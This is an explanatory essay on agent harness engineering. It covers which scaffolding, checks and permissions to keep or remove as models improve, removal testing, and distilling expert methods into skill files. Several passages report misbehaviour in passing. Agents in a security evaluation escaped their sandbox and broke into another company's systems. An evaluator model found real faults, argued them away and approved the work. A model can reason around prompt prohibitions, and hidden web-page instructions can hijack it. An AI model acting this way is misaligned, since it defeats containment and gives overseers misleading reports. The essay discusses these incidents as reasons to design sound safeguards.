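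Most of that money went to building. The planner cost $0.46 and the evaluator's three rounds cost $10.39, together less than 9% of the total. But the evaluator's reports led to two more rounds of building, which cost $42.77. The evaluator had found that sound clips couldn't be dragged along the timeline and, a round later, that the record button switched on and off without recording anything.

These figures come from one run of each version, and the runs built different programs with different models, so the drop from $200 to about $125 doesn't measure how much removing the sprints saved. The evidence about the context resets is clearer, because the behaviour they were meant to correct had largely disappeared.

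Compaction and resets both deal with a full context window, but compaction became more useful as models improved. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, however much compaction it could use. With the same setup, Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. Better models gain more from compaction because it lets them choose what to remember, whereas with resets the harness controlled when the model started afresh.

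The folder Claude used for notes when playing Pokémon also needed no redesign as models improved. After 14,000 steps, Sonnet 3.5 had only reached the second town and had 31 files of notes, including two nearly identical ones about caterpillar Pokémon. After the same number of steps, Opus 4.6 had won three gym badges and had ten organised files, including a list of lessons from its own failures.

### Open-deep-research and Chung's rule

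Lance Martin took apart open-deep-research, an open-source report-writing workflow, in stages. He draws on Hyung Won Chung, then a researcher at OpenAI, whose rule is to add the structure that today's computation and data require and remove it later, because it will hold back further improvement.

Martin's early decision to avoid tool calling fitted the first half of the rule. Once tool calling improved, the decision kept his system from using the growing number of tools other developers were publishing.

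The rule that separate workers write separate sections lasted longer. Martin had introduced it for speed, and it caused disjointed reports that a better model would not have fixed. He could have missed this rule if he had checked only whether the model still had its old weaknesses. A team should therefore record why it added each part of the harness, including reasons unrelated to the model.

Martin still uses the LangGraph framework for general features such as checkpointing, which saves a run's state so it can resume. But he uses only its low-level building blocks, because they are easier to rearrange or remove.

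Developers can also remove structure too early. *The Evolution of the Agent Harness* (McAteer, 2026) gives the example of AutoGPT and BabyAGI, which let models work with full autonomy in the spring of 2023. At 95% reliability per step, a 20-step job succeeds only about 36% of the time. Developers of coding tools then went back to having a person direct the work, which McAteer thinks was right. Even the first version of the coding agent Devin succeeded in only about 15% of the tasks in one outside test. Chung's rule doesn't define "later", so a team can only find out when to remove structure by testing.

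### Coaching shrinks while record-keeping grows

Coaching has disappeared unevenly from Claude Code's instructions. They shrank only from 188 lines to 169 when Sonnet 4.5 arrived in September 2025, according to *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025), and some of the deleted lines seem to have been quick fixes that the new model no longer needed. In July 2026, Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) announced that the instructions had been cut by more than 80% for its more advanced models. Part of the reason, according to notes by the developer Simon Willison, is that including examples is no longer good practice with the latest models, and lists of prohibitions can make results worse.

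New models can also need new instructions. Opus 4.7 tended to write too much, so Anthropic changed Claude Code's instructions to curb this. The company adjusts the harness before every model release because each model behaves a little differently.

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven systems, most of them coding agents. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, has about 100 lines of code. Codex has more than a million, and nearly doubled in size in the 90 days before July 2026. Yet their reported scores on SWE-bench Verified are similar, at over 74% for mini-SWE-agent and 69.1% for Codex. The models and test conditions differed, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that Codex's extra code is not mainly there to help the model solve the task. Much of it handles security, the user interface, extensions and recovery from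 errors.

Barbaste and colleagues also found that some rules were moving from the instructions into software settings. The newest Codex prompts no longer contain the rule against committing code (saving changes to the project's permanent history). A setting now controls this, so the rule no longer depends on the model reading and following it.

*The Empire, Long Divided, Must Unite* (Dai, 2026) examines the revision histories of two open-source harnesses that started from opposite positions. Deepagents, from the company LangChain, started with a great deal built in. Its developers have since dropped its general instructions and much of its advice on using tools. They also removed planning from the default setup, keeping it as an option for one model.

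Pi started with four tools and instructions of about 300 tokens, and its central loop still fits in a file of 796 lines. But the whole project has grown to about 146,000 lines, and Dai sums up the trend as "thinner in coaching, thicker in durability". The additions include a permanent record of each session, a way to resume after a crash, and a long list of differences between models and the services that supply them. They also include two versions of compaction, which Pi's developers had once rejected.

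A revision history shows what developers changed, but not whether the changes helped. Dai chose only three harnesses, the third of which reuses some of Pi's code. He was also the only person to check what AI agents had found in the source. Neither Dai nor Barbaste and colleagues ran the systems, and the latter had to study Claude Code from a leaked or otherwise unofficial copy. Still, both studies found that developers are adding a lot of code that has little to do with how well a model thinks.

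This code counts against McAteer's prediction that models will absorb the harness until the only parts left serve human attention, because a record that lets a run survive a server failure serves neither human attention nor the model's reasoning. It isn't evidence against Sutton, whose argument is about knowledge of how to solve a problem.

Better models make recovery more important because people give them longer jobs. In a talk covered by AI Engineer, a member of Anthropic's staff said that Claude Code's runs had grown from roughly 20 minutes to days. If a server failure interrupted an agent once per 100 hours of work on average, a 20-minute run would have a 0.3% chance of being interrupted, and a three-day run would have a 51% chance.

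In *Scaling Managed Agents*, Anthropic describes keeping the record, the harness and the agent's workspace in one container, a sealed-off environment on a server. If the container failed, the whole session was lost. The engineers moved the record outside the container so that a new copy of the harness can read it and continue from the last event. They expect to keep replacing the harness, and designed the record not to depend on any particular one.

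Recovery code can have serious faults. Dai found that Pi could mistake a message about a temporarily busy service for a sign that the context window was full. It would then run an older form of compaction, which permanently replaced the conversation with a summary. That decision doesn't involve the model, so a better model wouldn't prevent the mistake.

### Facts, preferences and checks

A model can't learn a client's unwritten wishes from its training, so developers have to keep supplying them. Barbaste and colleagues examined eleven systems, and eight of them automatically look for text files in which users describe their project. A better model may need less explanation and find more of the facts by reading the project, but it can't find facts that nobody has recorded.

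Public knowledge is different, because the next model may have learned it. In March 2026, the Anthropic engineer had to add instructions on how to build an AI agent into an application, because the subject was too new for Claude's training data to cover well. These instructions may become unnecessary as more people write about it. The battery agent's notes on a test standard published last month may also become unnecessary, but its notes on what the client already knows will stay useful.

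Preferences last when models improve, but developers don't have to state all of them. For website design, the same engineer scored pages on overall design, originality, technical craft and ease of use. Claude already did well on craft and ease of use, so the engineer gave more weight to overall design and originality. A line saying that the best designs are "museum quality" had the side effect of making the websites look more alike.

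As models improve, checks become unnecessary one task at a time. With Opus 4.5, the evaluator found important faults throughout the build. Opus 4.6 could do more of the work reliably, and on those parts the evaluator only added cost, though it remained useful on the most difficult parts. If users respond to better models by asking for more ambitious programs, the evaluator will always be useful for some of the work. The engineer therefore expects some kinds of harness to stay useful as models improve, though which kinds will change.

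A check is also more likely to last if it supplies new evidence. Even a very capable model can't confirm that a record button works until something presses it. A stronger model may press the button without being told to, in which case the agent still needs the browser but not a separate evaluator. A second opinion from the same model is less certain to help. In early tests, Claude as evaluator would find a real fault, reason that it didn't matter and approve the work. The engineer had to read its logs and revise its instructions several times before its judgements were reasonable.

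### Why permissions differ from coaching

Coaching tells an agent how to do its work well. An instruction to read the test standard before comparing results, for example, is useful only as long as its author makes that decision better than the agent would. A permission determines what the agent may do. The battery agent might be allowed to read a client's files but not to email them to anyone, because the files belong to the client. That limit would make just as much sense if the agent knew more about batteries than everyone at the company, just as banks require a second signature on large payments even from their best employees.

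Permissions matter more as models improve, because a more capable agent can do more damage when it makes a mistake, pursues the wrong goal or follows an attacker's instructions. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security evaluation escaped from their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. *Agent harness engineering* (Shaket, 2026) starts from this incident and argues that abilities will move into the model while permissions, sandboxes and policies have to stay in the infrastructure.

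A prohibition in the prompt isn't enough to stop a model, since the model can overlook it or reason its way around it. Hiding a tool isn't enough either. The documentation of the third harness in Dai's study warns that its function for restricting tools affects what the model sees and is "not a permission boundary". The code that enforces a rule also has to be correct. In deepagents, a rule against deleting the folder /secrets didn't cover //secrets, because the harness treated these as different names while the operating system treats them as the same folder.

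Some security measures assume the model can't do certain things, and these can become outdated just as coaching can. An agent often needs a token, a kind of password, to use another service. Developers commonly limit what each token allows, but Anthropic points out that this assumes Claude can't do much harm with a limited one. Its engineers instead keep tokens out of the environment where Claude's code runs, and a separate program holds them and makes the calls to outside services. Even if an attacker hides instructions in a web page and Claude obeys them, Claude's code can't reach the tokens to steal them.

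How developers enforce permissions can also change. Claude Code has an automatic mode in which a second copy of Claude judges whether a command is safe, so the user doesn't have to approve each one. Anthropic recommends this mode only for tasks whose general direction the user trusts, and still suggests asking for confirmation before actions that are hard to undo. Hermes, a system in the study by Barbaste and colleagues, keeps blocking twelve kinds of dangerous command even after a user turns off all other approvals.

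Harnesses need permissions, but developers don't always build them. Codex and Gemini CLI use the operating system to confine their agents. Hermes and OpenCode, which are also very large projects, do not, and Pi leaves confinement to its users.

### A removal test for each new model

A team can find out which parts it still needs by running the same tasks several times with and without each one and comparing success, cost and severe failures. A part that no longer raises success can still be worth keeping if it lowers cost, as planning did for strong models in earlier experiments. Severe failures, such as deleting a client's files, should be counted separately because an average can hide them.

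The comparison must run the new model both with and without the part. If the team instead compares the old model using the part to the new model without it, the new model's other improvements could hide any loss from removing the part. The team also needs to record exactly what it ran. In *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, Floridi (2026) divides a harness into eight components for this purpose and notes that some agents change their own tools and settings during a run.

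Many teams control only part of their harness. *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes the inner harness, which comes from a vendor, from the outer harness of instructions, skill files and tools that users add. The two change on different schedules, so a vendor's update during the test can spoil the comparison.

Noise is a bigger problem than most teams expect. Suppose a checklist raises the battery agent's true success rate from 70% to 80%, and the team tests it by running the agent 20 times with the checklist and 20 times without. On average, the runs with the checklist will have two more successes. But the number of successes in each set varies by chance, with a variance of 20 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 3.2 with the checklist and 20 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 4.2 without it, so the difference between the sets has a standard deviation of √7.4 ≈ 2.7, which is larger than the expected gain. The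 table shows how often the team would see no benefit and might delete a useful part.

| Runs of each version | Chance that the version without the checklist does at least as well |
|---|---|
| 20 | 29% |
| 50 | 15% |
| 100 | 6% |
| 200 | 1% |

Noise can also lead a team to keep a useless part. If the true success rate is 75% with or without the checklist, the version with it will still succeed on at least two more tasks out of 20 about 29% of the time. These calculations assume independent runs and equally difficult tasks. Repeating the same 20 tasks ten times gives a more precise result for those tasks, but the team needs a wider variety of tasks to know whether the result applies to others.

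Testing parts one at a time can make a useful part look unnecessary when another part catches the same errors. If both the checklist and a final review catch misread temperatures, removing either will seem harmless, but removing both will let the errors through. The team should test the remaining parts again after each deletion. If it removes the final review, it needs another way to judge the results.

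The test is least informative about severe failures, because they are rare. If an agent completes 200 runs without one, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, since an agent with that rate has a 5% chance of completing 200 runs without a severe failure. At 10,000 runs a month, that rate would mean 150 severe failures a month. 200 clean runs may justify deleting a checklist, but not giving the agent access to the client's email.

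## Is it worth writing human working methods into agents now?

Some people who accept Sutton's lesson still recommend writing experts' methods into agents, because learned methods may take years to develop. This can help within months if the expert knows something the model doesn't. But in a recent test on engineering projects, experts' methods slightly lowered agents' scores, while a clear description of the desired result raised them greatly.

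### The argument and its premises

The argument for distilling now runs as follows:

1. Agents trained on outcomes will eventually work better than agents that follow methods people wrote down.
2. Scarce training data and incoherence on long tasks will delay this.
3. Some of the work matters before then.
4. In the meantime, experts' methods make agents better.
5. Developers should therefore distil those methods and write them into agents now.

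The argument doesn't need its first premise, that outcome training will eventually overtake written methods. If it never does, the methods stay useful for longer and the case for writing them is stronger. The premise is a concession to Sutton, and accepting it limits how long the methods can remain useful.

Writing human methods into agents is worthwhile only if models will take a while to do as well without them, whatever the reason for the delay. If next month's model does the job just as well without the expert's help, the expert's time was wasted. In software, the two causes named here now seem likely to delay models by a few years at most. In work that is hard to score, poor judgement may hold agents back for longer, so it is safer to assume a delay for the battery report than for a computer program.

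The third premise is false for any job that can wait. A company that wants to reorganise its old test reports could leave the job for a year and probably pay less, but it can't wait for a better model if it has to decide this winter whether to recall a home battery.

Writing experts' methods into agents now is worthwhile only if the methods improve the agents, however long it takes for learning from outcomes to replace them. Skill files raised average scores in earlier tests, but many of those files contained facts, formulas and working code as well as methods, so the methods may not explain the gain. The argument also leaves out the expert's time. An expert who spends three weeks explaining a method isn't doing their job during those weeks, and might have helped the agent more by marking its reports.

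### How teams distil a method

In the 1980s and 1990s, knowledge engineers building expert systems developed the main techniques for recording how experts work. *BC Protocol* (2026) describes three of them. In a structured interview, the expert answers prepared questions about each step of a decision. In a think-aloud session, the expert talks while doing the job. In the critical decision method, an interviewer reconstructs how the expert judged a past high-pressure case. The engineers wanted if-then rules that a program could apply. Language models can use ordinary prose, so an interviewer can now keep the explanations and exceptions too.

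In *How to Build AI Agents by Augmenting LLMs*, Ulan uulu, Kulyabin and colleagues (2026) built an agent at Siemens that draws charts of engineering simulations. To build it, they interviewed an expert on the simulation software and an expert on chart design for 60 to 90 minutes each. They asked the experts to describe their usual process, and gave them example tasks to bring out knowledge they might not have mentioned.

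In the interviews, the software expert gave firm rules, such as checking that an optimisation has settled on a stable result before analysing it, and the team turned these into Python code. The chart designer gave principles that called for more judgement, such as showing no more than two variables on one kind of plot, and the team put these in the model's instructions. Neither the code nor the instructions worked well alone. The first charts were also poor, so the team went back to the designer for more rules.

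Twelve people then rated charts from five tasks on a scale from 0 to 3. The agent averaged 2.60, compared with 0.85 for a model that could look up manuals and code examples but had no expert rules. In one chart, the simpler system plotted 14 quantities on a single unreadable scale. The experiment was small, and Siemens tested its own system on examples it chose. Some of the gain also came from conventions the simpler system could not have guessed, such as drawing a variable with a dashed line if it hasn't settled.

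A team could distil a method for the battery agent in a similar way. It would watch a safety analyst write two or three real reports and, at each decision, record what the analyst had seen, chosen and rejected, and why. The rejected options are especially valuable because they don't appear in the finished report. If the analyst leaves out a promising fire test because the cells were only half charged, the agent can apply the same reason to tests the analyst never saw.

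The team would then decide where to put each piece of knowledge. A fixed rule, such as recording the state of charge for every test, can become a check in code. Advice on when a small test is still worth citing belongs in a skill file, with the conditions where it applies and an example of an exception. Existing records can shorten the work. *COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (2026) describes a system that builds skill files from chat logs, documents and email. The system keeps the sources, correction history and limits of use visible, so people can inspect what they install.

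The last step is to test the agent on cases the expert has judged but the team didn't use to write the file. Kassis (2026), in *mimeo*, recommends comparing the agent's choices with the expert's, including which clues it notices and when it stops looking.

Kassis's own experiments show why these cases have to be hard. He tested files that a program had compiled from the public work of four well-known experts. An agent with the files answered all 20 obscure questions about the experts' views. It answered 15 to 17 with a simple keyword search of the same sources, and never more than 10 without access to them. But in engineering tasks, the agent found 94% to 97% of the planted problems whether or not it had a file, which left almost no room for improvement. The files gave the agent access to what the experts had said, but the experiments couldn't show whether the files improved its judgement.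 A team testing the battery agent should therefore include cases that the agent gets wrong on its own.

### What experts can't put into words

Tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and struggle to explain, is the hardest kind to distil. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of its researchers and engineers, gives the example of coaxing a cell line to grow. Language models have learned much of what is in papers and textbooks, but they lack this practical knowledge. Scientists used to convey it to AI tools through long prompts, purpose-built harnesses or retraining. Now they can write some of it into skill files, which are easy to make and share.

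In an interview with Google DeepMind, computational biologist Natasha Latysheva says she has distilled parts of her research process into skill files. She expects scientists to start the day by reviewing the experiments and analyses their agents ran overnight and adjusting their direction. The article doesn't measure how much such files help and claims only that they make "some of this know-how portable".

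That caution is justified, because an interview can capture only what the expert can say. According to *4D-ARE* (2026), experts who are asked how they know that an inventory problem is behind a low completion rate answer, "I just see the pattern." *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) is more optimistic and says that expert-written files capture tacit judgement precisely.

An experiment on maths tutoring supports the sceptics. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of advice on how to respond to a pupil's mistake. The first was a three-step method that earlier researchers had developed from interviews with four expert tutors. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, produced the second by reading 320 conversations, each with a novice's and an expert's reply to the same mistake, and describing how the experts seemed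 to think.

GPT-4o then used each kind of advice to answer new pupils. Its replies scored 0.25 points higher on a 10-point scale with the advice inferred from behaviour than with the advice from interviews. Novice tutors who read the inferred advice also came about half a point closer to the experts' scores than those who read the advice from interviews. When the researchers made GPT-4o fit its advice into three steps, like the advice from interviews, the replies got slightly worse.

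The study also had GPT-4o write advice without seeing any conversations, and that advice did about as well as the advice from the interviews. The experts had apparently told the interviewers little of use that the model couldn't have written itself, though their behaviour did contain something new.

It is hard to tell how much more. Most of the gain was in how caring and human the replies sounded, and usefulness improved only marginally. GPT-4o also scored the replies, and it rated those it wrote without any advice almost exactly as highly as the expert tutors' replies. Either the experts had little to teach the model or the scale didn't measure what they do best, though Cho and colleagues did check the scale against ratings by experienced human tutors.

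The team building the battery agent should compare the analyst's description of the work with the recordings of it. The analyst may describe reading the test standard first, while the recordings show a quick search for recalls before that. The team shouldn't assume that the recordings show the better method, because people take shortcuts when they are tired or short of time. It can ask the analyst about the difference and, if the answer doesn't settle it, try both methods on the judged cases.

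Even a perfect record of an expert's method includes the expert's mistakes. Google DeepMind describes how Gary Peltz of Stanford University used a literature review and decades of experience to choose two existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. The company's Co-Scientist agent chose three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of the agent's did. This is a single case, reported by the agent's developer. Co-Scientist also uses some human working methods, since its subagents propose, criticise and rank ideas much as a research group would.

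### Mollick's case against mapping the process

In 2025, Ethan Mollick, who teaches management at the Wharton School, questioned whether companies need to understand how they work before they use AI agents. His One Useful Thing essay, *The Bitter Lesson versus The Garbage Can*, starts from *Moving off the Map*, Ruthanne Huising's study of employees who mapped how their organisations really operated.

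*Can you know too much about your organization?* (Huising, 2019) follows six teams in five organisations. Their members, successful employees with about 14 years' experience on average, mapped every activity, handoff and tool involved in making a product or processing a claim. Huising describes the system as the result of years of "patches, workarounds, political truces, and shadow systems", though the team members had assumed that somebody had designed it. Mollick's essay adds that the teams discovered whole processes producing output that nobody used. One chief executive, when a manager took him through the map, put his head on the table and said that things were even worse than he had imagined.

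Afterwards, 25 of the employees went back to their old careers and 23 moved into jobs devoted to changing organisations. Those 23 no longer thought they could achieve much in their previous roles.

Mollick connects this study with the garbage can model, a theory in which problems, solutions and decision-makers meet partly by chance. If companies work like this, conventional automation is slow, because somebody first has to find out what the real process is. Sutton's lesson suggests to Mollick that companies could start from the output instead. They could define a good sales report or customer conversation, train an AI system to produce it, and let the system work out the steps, without the chief executive having to repair every broken process. Companies that had spent years refining their operations might then lose much of their advantage to anyone who could recognise good work and supply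 enough examples of it.

To illustrate the difference, Mollick asked two agents for a chart comparing the ratings of the best human chess player and the best chess computer over the years. Manus, which ran on Claude, had hundreds of lines of handwritten instructions and always began with a to-do list. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI had trained on the outcomes of tasks, made no such list. Both produced a chart, but for Deep Blue's rating, which nobody ever measured officially, Manus relied on a speculative Reddit discussion, while ChatGPT agent found better sources, including an article in The Atlantic. When Mollick asked for the chart as a working Excel file, ChatGPT agent's file worked and Manus's had errors.

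Mollick expected ChatGPT agent to improve faster than Manus, because OpenAI could add computation and examples while Manus needed more handcrafting. He didn't claim that his comparison settled which agent was better. The agents ran on different models and he described only one request, so the comparison illustrates his argument but doesn't test it. He also left open the possibility that organisations would prove too messy for AI to navigate without understanding them.

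Huising's findings are a stronger argument against copying a company's procedures than against learning from an individual expert. The battery analyst may retype every figure by hand only because two departments use incompatible spreadsheets. An agent that copied this step would preserve a workaround it didn't need. Asking why each step exists helps to catch such cases, and can also show that an odd-looking step has a purpose. A reader who advises non-profit organisations commented on Mollick's essay that a meeting with no useful output may hold a team together. A definition of good output could easily omit this benefit.

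### Mollick's change of mind

Mollick had raised the possibility in 2025, but he went on to assume that people would have to organise agents much as managers organise staff. He thought that getting agents to work well as a group would take time and careful design, like building a company. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, published in October 2026, he admitted that he had been wrong (Mollick, 2026). He says he "fell prey to The Bitter Lesson", and that organising work is one more thing AI can learn.

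Mollick's main example is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics about the equations of fluid flow. Thousands of agents solved it in 88 hours, exchanging about 2.7 million messages. OpenAI set the goals, divided the agents into a few groups and changed their direction once. Its Codex agent passed the best ideas between groups, and the agents within each group coordinated themselves. Mollick points out that no human manager could have decided which of the 2.7 million messages mattered.

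He sees the same thing on a smaller scale in his own work. When he asked Codex to brainstorm and evaluate ideas for a post, it started three agents. After he described three teams in a few sentences, it started thirteen agents.

These examples are good evidence that agents can organise large projects without a detailed human plan, and they are consistent with the machine-learning experiments in which designed teams did no better than a single session. But Mollick doesn't compare the self-organised agents with agents in a human-designed structure. A proof also has a definite standard of success, which most office work lacks.

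*The Organizational AI Gap* (Mollick, 2026) reports that, as of the end of November, agents understood individual users well but still hadn't learned the unwritten rules of human teams, such as who gets to decide. It cites a study in which Google researchers placed an agent on more than 20 teams for five months. The agent did a lot of useful work, but when a colleague asked in passing about a poster, it shared the draft before the person making it was ready to show it.

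Agents may need less instruction in how to organise their own work than in how a particular group of people works. A battery company might not have to tell its agent how to divide up a literature search, but it should probably tell the agent that the legal department sees any mention of a recall first.

### When good output is the hard part

Mollick's alternative saves companies trouble only if they can define good output, and the theory he borrowed gives a reason to doubt that they can. *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (Cohen, March and Olsen, 1972) describes organisations that don't understand their own processes, whose decision-makers come and go, and whose goals are inconsistent and poorly defined. Such an organisation "discovers preferences through action", so it can't write a complete definition of success beforehand. Cohen, March and Olsen found these features most obvious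 in universities and similar institutions, but thought every organisation had them some of the time.

*Buildrix* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested definitions and methods separately. It used eight projects that building engineers had already completed, such as predicting how many people would be in a building the next day. Each engineer first described the task as if handing it to a colleague. A language model then questioned the engineer until the goal, inputs, required files and scoring were clear. Finally, the engineer added advice on how to do the job. Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI attempted the projects using the different versions of the task descriptions. The first row of the table covers seven projects and the second covers all eight.

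| What the researchers added | Average score out of 100 | Runs that met every requirement |
|---|---|---|
| A clear specification, in place of the first request | 27 to 75 | 5% to 76% |
| The engineer's advice, on top of the specification | 77 to 74 | 79% to 68% |

In this test, experts' methods did not improve agents on average. The advice raised the average score on two projects and lowered it on six. On a model of a heat pump, 15 of the 18 runs with the engineer's workflow followed it step by step and got the engineer's score of 94.4. Eleven other runs looked more closely at the errors at each outdoor temperature, found an operating mode that the engineer's method had missed, and scored 99.5 or more. On another project, the advice led agents to use unnecessarily heavy methods, and successful runs fell from 12 of 18 to 6.

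Part of the large gain from the specification came from telling agents what the scoring program checked, which many of the first requests had left out. On one project, nine runs collected the right weather data but failed because nobody had asked for columns with the coordinates. A human client might have accepted that work or asked for the missing columns. The averages also cover only eight projects and could change as Jiang and colleagues add more.

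The experiment also showed how hard it is to define good output. The criteria for judging the result were vague or missing in every first request, although seven of the eight contributors described themselves as builders of agents. These criteria needed more clarification than anything else. A full specification took a median of 16 rounds of questions and 65 minutes of the engineer's time, which is still short compared with the 8 to 160 hours the engineers had spent on the projects.

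Jiang and colleagues conclude that expert knowledge can help when it defines requirements and checks but can hurt when it prescribes a method. On this view, interviewers should spend less time asking experts how they work and more time asking how they recognise good work.

That may not be much easier for the battery report. The engineering projects ended in files and numbers that a program could score. A grader of battery reports might have to decide whether the report gives the most space to the most serious hazard, which requires knowing which hazard that is. The definition of good output would then contain much of the expertise that the company had hoped to avoid distilling.

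Handing the decision to a language model doesn't solve this. Kassis asked four models to compare advice written with and without an expert's file. The advice written with the file won between 17% and 61% of comparisons, depending on which model judged. The same models agreed much more closely on questions with an answer key. A company can avoid writing a complete definition by having the analyst mark a set of reports and explain the marks, but that takes expert time too.

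### A break-even example

Whether distilling is worthwhile also depends on how soon it saves as much time as it took. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose a company spends 15 working days, including the analyst's time, building a skill file and checks for its battery reports. Upkeep takes one day a month, and better reports save six days of corrections a month. The net saving is five days a month, so the company recovers the 15 days after three months.

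Now suppose that a new model arrives every three months, starting three months after the team finishes, and that each one has an even chance of making the work useless. On average, that takes two models, so the work has an expected life of 3/0.5 = 6 months. The expected net gain is 6 × 5 − 15 = 15 days.

Outcomes vary widely around the average. Half the time, the first new model makes the work useless just as it has saved as much time as it took, so the company gains nothing. A quarter of the time the company gains 15 days, and in the remaining quarter it gains 30 or more. The table shows how the result depends on the assumptions.

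| Change to the example | Expected life | Expected net gain |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 6 months | 15 days |
| Each new model has a 75% chance of making the work useless | 4 months | 5 days |
| The first new model arrives after one month | 4 months | 5 days |
| The work saves three days a month instead of six | 6 months | −3 days |
| The team keeps using it for three months too long, losing five days a month | 6 months | 0 days |

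The monthly saving matters most and is easy to overestimate, so the team should measure it with a removal test. The saving also depends on volume, so a company that writes two battery reports a year couldn't save six days a month, while a software vendor with thousands of customers could justify a much larger investment.

### What is left when a method goes out of date

The example assumes that everything the team built becomes useless at once, but some of it may last. If the analyst spent five of the 15 days marking old reports and explaining the marks, the company can use those reports to test every later model.

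Recorded methods can also become training data. *BC Protocol* proposes recording structured conversations between two experts so that developers can train models on the reasoning. *Skill-to-LoRA* (2026) replaces the text of a skill file with a small set of extra weights trained for that skill, so the agent doesn't have to read the file each time. In both cases, the model still learns a human way of working. Grades on finished reports could be more valuable, because developers could use them to build a verifier for outcome training and leave the model free to find a better method. But a company that only rents access to a frontier model may have no way to train it, so tests are a more dependable benefit than training.

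The opposite risk is that nobody removes the method when it stops helping. According to Google DeepMind, early harnesses with detailed instructions for planning and using tools often didn't carry over to later generations of the models they were built for. Skill files can go wrong in the same way. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) explains that once an agent has loaded a file, it can affect the agent's plans, tests and decision to stop, and can mislead the agent if the file's assumptions don't fit the task.

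People seem slow to repair skill files. Hong (2026), in *From Anatomy to Smells*, studied 238 skill files from real use and found at least one breach of recommended practice in more than 99% of them. The flaws rarely disappeared as the files changed. Many may be harmless, since a breach of recommended practice doesn't prove that a file lowers an agent's performance.

To limit the damage, the software developer Atharva Raykar, in *Artisanal shims for the bitter lesson age*, advises developers to build handmade parts when a model isn't yet good enough for a task, but to make them especially easy to remove. For the battery agent, the team could keep the analyst's working steps in one file, separate from the marked reports and automatic checks. When a new model arrives, the team can switch off the steps and use the marked reports to check whether the agent still needs them.
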